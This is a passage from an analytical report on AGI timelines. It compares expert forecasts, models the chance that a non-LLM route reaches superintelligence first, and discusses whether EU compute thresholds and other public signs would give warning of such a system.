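| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2026 | About a 50% chance that AGI needs one or two more big ideas |

These positions are less similar than they look. Karpathy thinks today's agents lack important abilities, including continual learning, but he expects developers to solve these problems with a lot of work. His ten-year forecast mostly reflects how long he thinks it will take to improve LLMs, so it could be right even if no other route contributes.

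Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made his remark in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could count on better results from larger training runs. He thought current methods would keep improving but would still lack something important, because the models generalise much worse than people do. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He didn't say how he planned to build one, so outsiders can't tell whether it would count as a non-LLM route.

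DeepMind might add a missing idea to Gemini, so Hassabis's 50% estimate implies at most a 50% chance that another route reaches AGI first because of that idea.

### The dispute over AGI by 2032

The forum author made the most confident claim in the table. Byrnes's reply is instructive because he agrees with the author that LLMs won't lead to AGI. The author doubted LLMs because benchmarks mostly cover tasks a computer can grade, companies were seeing little economic benefit, and scaling seemed to be running out of data. The author expected another paradigm to succeed eventually, but thought it "extremely unlikely" that one could go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

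Byrnes objected to that last step. In 2018, he pointed out, the method behind LLMs was little more than one or two papers, and the best AI systems couldn't pass a school science test. Most people would have thought it absurd to predict that within seven years the method would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and produce systems that pass doctoral exams in every field. Researchers now have far more computing power and better software, so the next method could develop faster. He added that it might already exist in papers few people have read, in which case its development wouldn't have to wait for a new discovery. He wrote that he wouldn't have objected to an estimate below 20%.

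The author answered that seven years of LLMs hadn't produced AGI, so the example didn't show that seven years was enough. Other comparisons give much longer periods, such as the 41 years between an early form of backpropagation in 1970 and neural networks' success in image recognition. The author concluded that nobody could know which comparison was right.

That is a good reason to doubt a short timeline, but it is also a reason to doubt the 0.1%. The duration-based formula described earlier gives about a 47% chance of a change as important as the transformer within seven years of October 2025. Even if LLMs had no chance of leading to AGI, the overall chance of AGI by 2032 would stay below 0.1% only if such a change had less than about a 1 in 470 chance of leading to it by then. Someone who says the relevant timescale is unknowable can't justify a probability that low.

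The author also gave playing a video game they had never seen as one example of a task LLMs were sure to fail. Eleven months later, GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that the author should have been less certain about what LLMs couldn't do, though it doesn't show that they will reach AGI.

### Who benefits from each answer

Many of the people making these predictions have something to gain from them. Fortune noted that predictions of early AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computing hardware. Altman and Amodei need investors to keep paying for that hardware. LeCun, Silver and Sutskever have raised large sums for companies that make more sense if LLMs fall short.

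Academics also have an interest in whether scaling is enough. AAAI points out that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them. If scaling isn't enough, research that universities can afford becomes more important. In the chapter on hype, 74% of respondents said that hype was driving the direction of AI research, so some may have seen the survey as a chance to push back.

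Forecasters often have less money at stake but still have reputations to protect. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are best known for *AI 2027*, and they graded the scenario themselves, estimating that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions that resolved within a few years, and most of them won't know for a long time whether they were right about 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them had moved their dates earlier in recent years, but none was especially reliable. 80,000 Hours itself encourages people to work on AI risks, advice that is more persuasive if AGI is near.

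A financial interest doesn't make a prediction wrong, and people also choose their jobs because of what they already believe. LeCun criticised LLMs for years before he had a company to promote. Predictions that go against a person's interests are more informative, and Hassabis's is the clearest example. His company sells access to one of the leading LLMs, yet he thinks there is an even chance that AGI needs something more. But DeepMind also develops world models and reinforcement learning agents, so it would be better placed than most of its rivals if LLMs weren't enough.

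## How a second route changes a forecast

A forecaster can allow for another route to superintelligence without knowing which one will work. The simplest method uses three numbers: the probability that LLMs can reach it, a yearly chance of success for LLMs, and a yearly chance for all other routes combined. The last number has a large effect on the forecast and is the hardest to estimate.

Experts tend to take one side. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sorts them into three camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" expect it within a few decades but think deep learning alone is not enough. Sceptics think AGI will require more radical changes and may not arrive until the 2050s or later. The review warns that planning for the earliest dates may be premature, while waiting for certainty may leave society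 unprepared. A model with two routes lets a forecaster give each view some weight.

### The earlier of two dates

As before, *L* is the date at which LLMs reach superintelligence and *R* is the date at which the first non-LLM route does. Superintelligence arrives at the earlier of the two. The model needs four more symbols:

- *p* is the probability that LLMs can reach superintelligence at all.
- *m* is the hazard rate for LLMs if they can.
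- *n* is the hazard rate for all other routes together.
- *t* is the number of years from now.

Suppose LLMs can succeed, and that both rates stay constant. The chance that neither LLMs nor a rival has succeeded after *t* years is *e*^(−(*m* + *n*)*t*). When one of them does succeed, the chance that it is the rival equals the rival's share of the combined rate, *n*/(*m* + *n*). The chance that a rival wins within *t* years is therefore

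*n*/(*m* + *n*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*m* + *n*)*t*))

If LLMs can't succeed, the rival route has no competition, so its chance is 1 − *e*^(−*nt*). The forecaster multiplies the first result by *p* and the second by 1 − *p*, then adds them.

Because *n* covers every other route, small chances add up. Someone who assigns a 0.6% chance per year to each of the five proposals in this report, and 1% to methods nobody has proposed yet, gets *n* = 0.04.

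### A worked example

As an illustration, let *p* = 0.6, *m* = 0.15 and *n* = 0.04. The duration-based formula gives about this value of *n* for a change as large as the transformer, if a third of such changes would be enough.

If LLMs could certainly reach superintelligence and were the only route to it, the chance of superintelligence within ten years would be 1 − *e*^(−1.5), or 78%. Allowing for the possibility that LLMs plateau lowers it to 60% of that, or 47%. Adding the other routes raises it to 64%.

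The median date moves even more. It is 4.6 years away if LLMs are certain to work, 12 years away if they might plateau, and about 6 years away once the model includes other routes. Someone who loses confidence in LLMs but ignores the other routes would delay the median by more than seven years, while the full model delays it by only a year and a half. Genewein and colleagues warn that the median may be of little use for decisions when the uncertainty is this large. In the full model, there is still a 36% chance that no route succeeds within ten years.

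The table shows how the ten-year results change with *n*.

| *n* | Superintelligence by any route | LLMs first | Another route first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.04 | 64% | 40% | 24% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 33% | 47% |

### Why the least-known number matters most

The other two numbers, *p* and *m*, affect a rival's chance of winning much less than *n* does. With *n* at 0.04, raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers that chance only from 27% to 21%. Doubling *m* lowers it from 24% to 20%, and halving *m* raises it to 27%. By comparison, doubling *n* raises it from 24% to 41%, and halving *n* lowers it to 13%.

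LLMs affect the rival's chance only by changing how long it has to succeed first. In this example, it has an average of about seven of the next ten years, counting the cases where LLMs never succeed. Its chance in each of those years is about *n*, so for small values of *n* its total chance is roughly 7*n*. Changing our beliefs about LLMs would change the seven years somewhat, but reasonable people could disagree about *n* by a factor of ten, because it depends on which past changes count and how many of them would have been enough.

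A forecaster who can't choose a rate should calculate the result for several and average the results. Equal weight on 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10 gives a 26% chance that a rival route reaches superintelligence first within ten years. Using the average rate, 0.05, would give 29%, which is slightly too high because each extra percentage point on the rate raises the chance by less than the one before.

Two of the model's simplifications raise the rival's chance of success. The first is a constant rate, which means that the rival could succeed tomorrow, although none of the five proposals has produced a system with broad abilities. If the rival could not succeed in the first three years, its ten-year chance would fall from 24% to 16%. The second is the assumption that some other route will work eventually. If the chance of that were only 50%, the rival's ten-year chance would fall from 24% to 12%.

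### When LLMs affect their rivals

The model so far treats the two routes as independent, but LLMs can help or hinder research on their rivals. LLM agents can write code and run small experiments for any approach. If this help doubled both rates, the rival's ten-year chance would rise from 24% to 34%, mostly because the rival would progress faster in the cases where LLMs plateau. If it doubled only *m*, the rival's chance would fall to 20%. Superintelligence would come sooner in both cases. The evidence so far is closer to the second, because LLM companies use their agents mainly to improve LLMs.

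LLMs also draw money and talent away from other research, which lowers *n*. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, said that fundamental research was no longer possible at such a commercial company (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). This is one former employee's opinion, and he responded by founding a company, Core Automation. But the LLM boom also funds some of its competitors. NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft were reportedly in talks to invest in Ineffable Intelligence before its first funding round closed (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*). The net effect on *n* is probably negative, but smaller than the difference in budgets suggests.

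A plateau would free up much of that money and talent, along with the data centres. Suppose *n* is 0.02 if LLMs can succeed and 0.07 if they can't, which keeps its average at 0.04. The chance of superintelligence within ten years rises from 64% to 69%, because other routes get more resources in the cases where LLMs fail. This assumes everyone recognises the plateau at once. If companies took five years to notice and *n* stayed at 0.02 until then, the chance would be back at 64%.

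Scott Alexander's prediction on Astral Codex Ten that companies would replace LLMs within months is an extreme version of this. In the model, it roughly corresponds to giving the rivals the same rate as LLMs, 0.15, after LLMs plateau. The ten-year chance then becomes 82%, and whether LLMs plateau hardly affects the date.

Conversely, whatever stops LLMs might also stop other routes, for example if superintelligence requires slow physical experiments or if a war cuts off the supply of chips. If *n* is 0.06 when LLMs can succeed and 0.01 when they can't, its average is still 0.04, but the chance of superintelligence within ten years drops to 56%. The difference between 56% and 69% matters, but it is smaller than the range of 52% to 80% that comes from not knowing *n* itself.

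### What a computing threshold would miss

Governments watch for dangerous AI partly by counting the computation used to train it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI implies about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1/500 of the EU threshold.

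A developer whose model will pass the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that this can provide early notice because large training runs take considerable planning and companies have to reserve the computers in advance. A group that needed ten chips for a few weeks could rent them without that planning.

The law can also cover smaller systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure of 10²³ FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. That is still five times Byrnes's figure, and it applies to models that generate language, images or video, so a system that only controlled robots wouldn't qualify. But the Commission can treat a smaller model as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. It can also decide that a model poses systemic risk regardless of how much compute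 its training used, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

These powers are useful only if someone knows the system exists. Most of the duties also don't begin until a company makes a model available in the EU, or uses it internally in ways that matter to customers or to people's rights. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have finished testing and exploring, so the new kind of AI may not go on sale before it becomes superintelligent.

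The EU counts all the computation used in training, and Oak would keep training for as long as it ran. One copy running on a single H100 chip at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but ten thousand such copies that shared what they learned could reach it in 12 days if regulators counted them as one model.

Whether a threshold would give any warning depends on how efficient the first working version is. Ryan Greenblatt suggests that it might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime. That would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the EU's threshold, so regulators would hear about that system, but perhaps not about later copies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. If a new paradigm improved at those rates, developers could train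 an equally capable system below the threshold after ten months to three years.

Supporters of compute thresholds don't claim that thresholds can catch everything. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training computation the most suitable measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a threshold as a filter that should trigger a closer look and that regulators need to keep updating. This defence is reasonable for LLMs, because their abilities have grown with the size of their training runs.

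Critics think the measure is already failing for LLMs. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, says the measure may quickly become a poor guide to risk as developers get more from small models. The researcher Sara Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Lowering the threshold enough to cover Byrnes's system would also cover very many harmless models.

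Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls a new paradigm speculative but says a much more efficient method could make the whole approach obsolete. He rates this as almost impossible to reverse. As an alternative, he discusses keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. He thinks few people can advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. Such tracking would work less well for a method from an obscure group. Byrnes doubts that governments could regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results.

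### Signs that a rival is gaining

Without a reliable threshold, observers would have to look for other evidence. Some of it would be public.

| Sign | Would it be public? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers move to a rival approach | Usually | Shows confidence, not results |
| A rival raises a lot of money or orders many chips | Usually | A cheap method may need neither |
| Small systems do well on test problems | Yes, while researchers publish | Many methods do well on test problems and go no further |
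| Performance improves predictably with computing or experience | Only if developers publish | The trend may level off |
| A group suddenly stops publishing | Yes, to specialists | There are many innocent explanations |
| A rival does valuable work that LLMs can't | Only if developers sell or announce it | May come very shortly before superintelligence |
| LLM progress slows | Mostly | Makes a plateau more likely but doesn't show that a rival works |

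A lack of publications can be evidence of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

Ineffable Intelligence shows how much outsiders can learn about a well-known group. The entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up the company, and the British company register listed it under him about two months before David Silver became a director. The press reported the funding talks before the round closed, and Stanciuc covered the company's computing deal on the day it was announced. According to Kahn, six senior recruits updated their LinkedIn profiles in September, and the company confirmed the hires but said nothing more. At least one investor (Heather Gorham, then at the venture capital firm Flying Fish) had contacted Silver earlier,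 in early 2024, to learn about new approaches to reinforcement learning.

All of this was evidence about people, money and computers, but it didn't show whether the superlearner worked. An observer who followed every announcement could reasonably have raised *n* a little, since more people were now trying, but could not have told whether the company was two years from success or twenty.

### Whether there would be no warning

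Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a small group "with essentially no warning", though he does describe some early signs. He thinks researchers are already publishing work that leads towards the new paradigm, and that an early version might make money in robotics. He compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming today. Probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, does best on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses, but most people in AI ignore it. The early signs of the new paradigm would look much like those from many other small fields.

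With *n* at 0.04, a rival has about an 8% chance of succeeding in the next two years. As a rough example, if a promising result on test problems would appear before 80% of real successes, but also 20% of the time when no success is near, then in 1,000 two-year periods it would appear in 64 of the 80 that end in success and in 184 of the other 920. Seeing it should therefore raise the chance of success from 8% to 26%. That is a good reason to look more closely, but about three in four such results would be false alarms. If the result appeared only 2% of the time when no success was near, seeing it would raise the chance to 78%. A system that started from axioms and proved theorems beyond the best LLMs might be that reliable a sign.

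Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes nearly the opposite of what Byrnes does. It assumes that the current paradigm will continue and that abilities won't make large jumps, so the risks it covers shouldn't surprise developers. In the worked example, the first assumption has at least a 24% chance of failing within ten years. The second could still hold, because a new paradigm could arrive with more than a year of visible progress if Greenblatt is right that weaker and more expensive versions come first.

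Tests might not settle the matter even if developers let outsiders run them. A test of an LLM shows roughly what it can do until developers release the next version. But a system that keeps learning, Byrnes points out, might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Evaluators would need to measure how fast it learns as well as what it knows, and repeat the test often.

Developers who recognised the danger could also give themselves more time. Byrnes thinks this would require one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithm secret, and spend its lead on careful testing. He expects the group would gain months at best. The secrecy would also hide the group's progress from everyone else.
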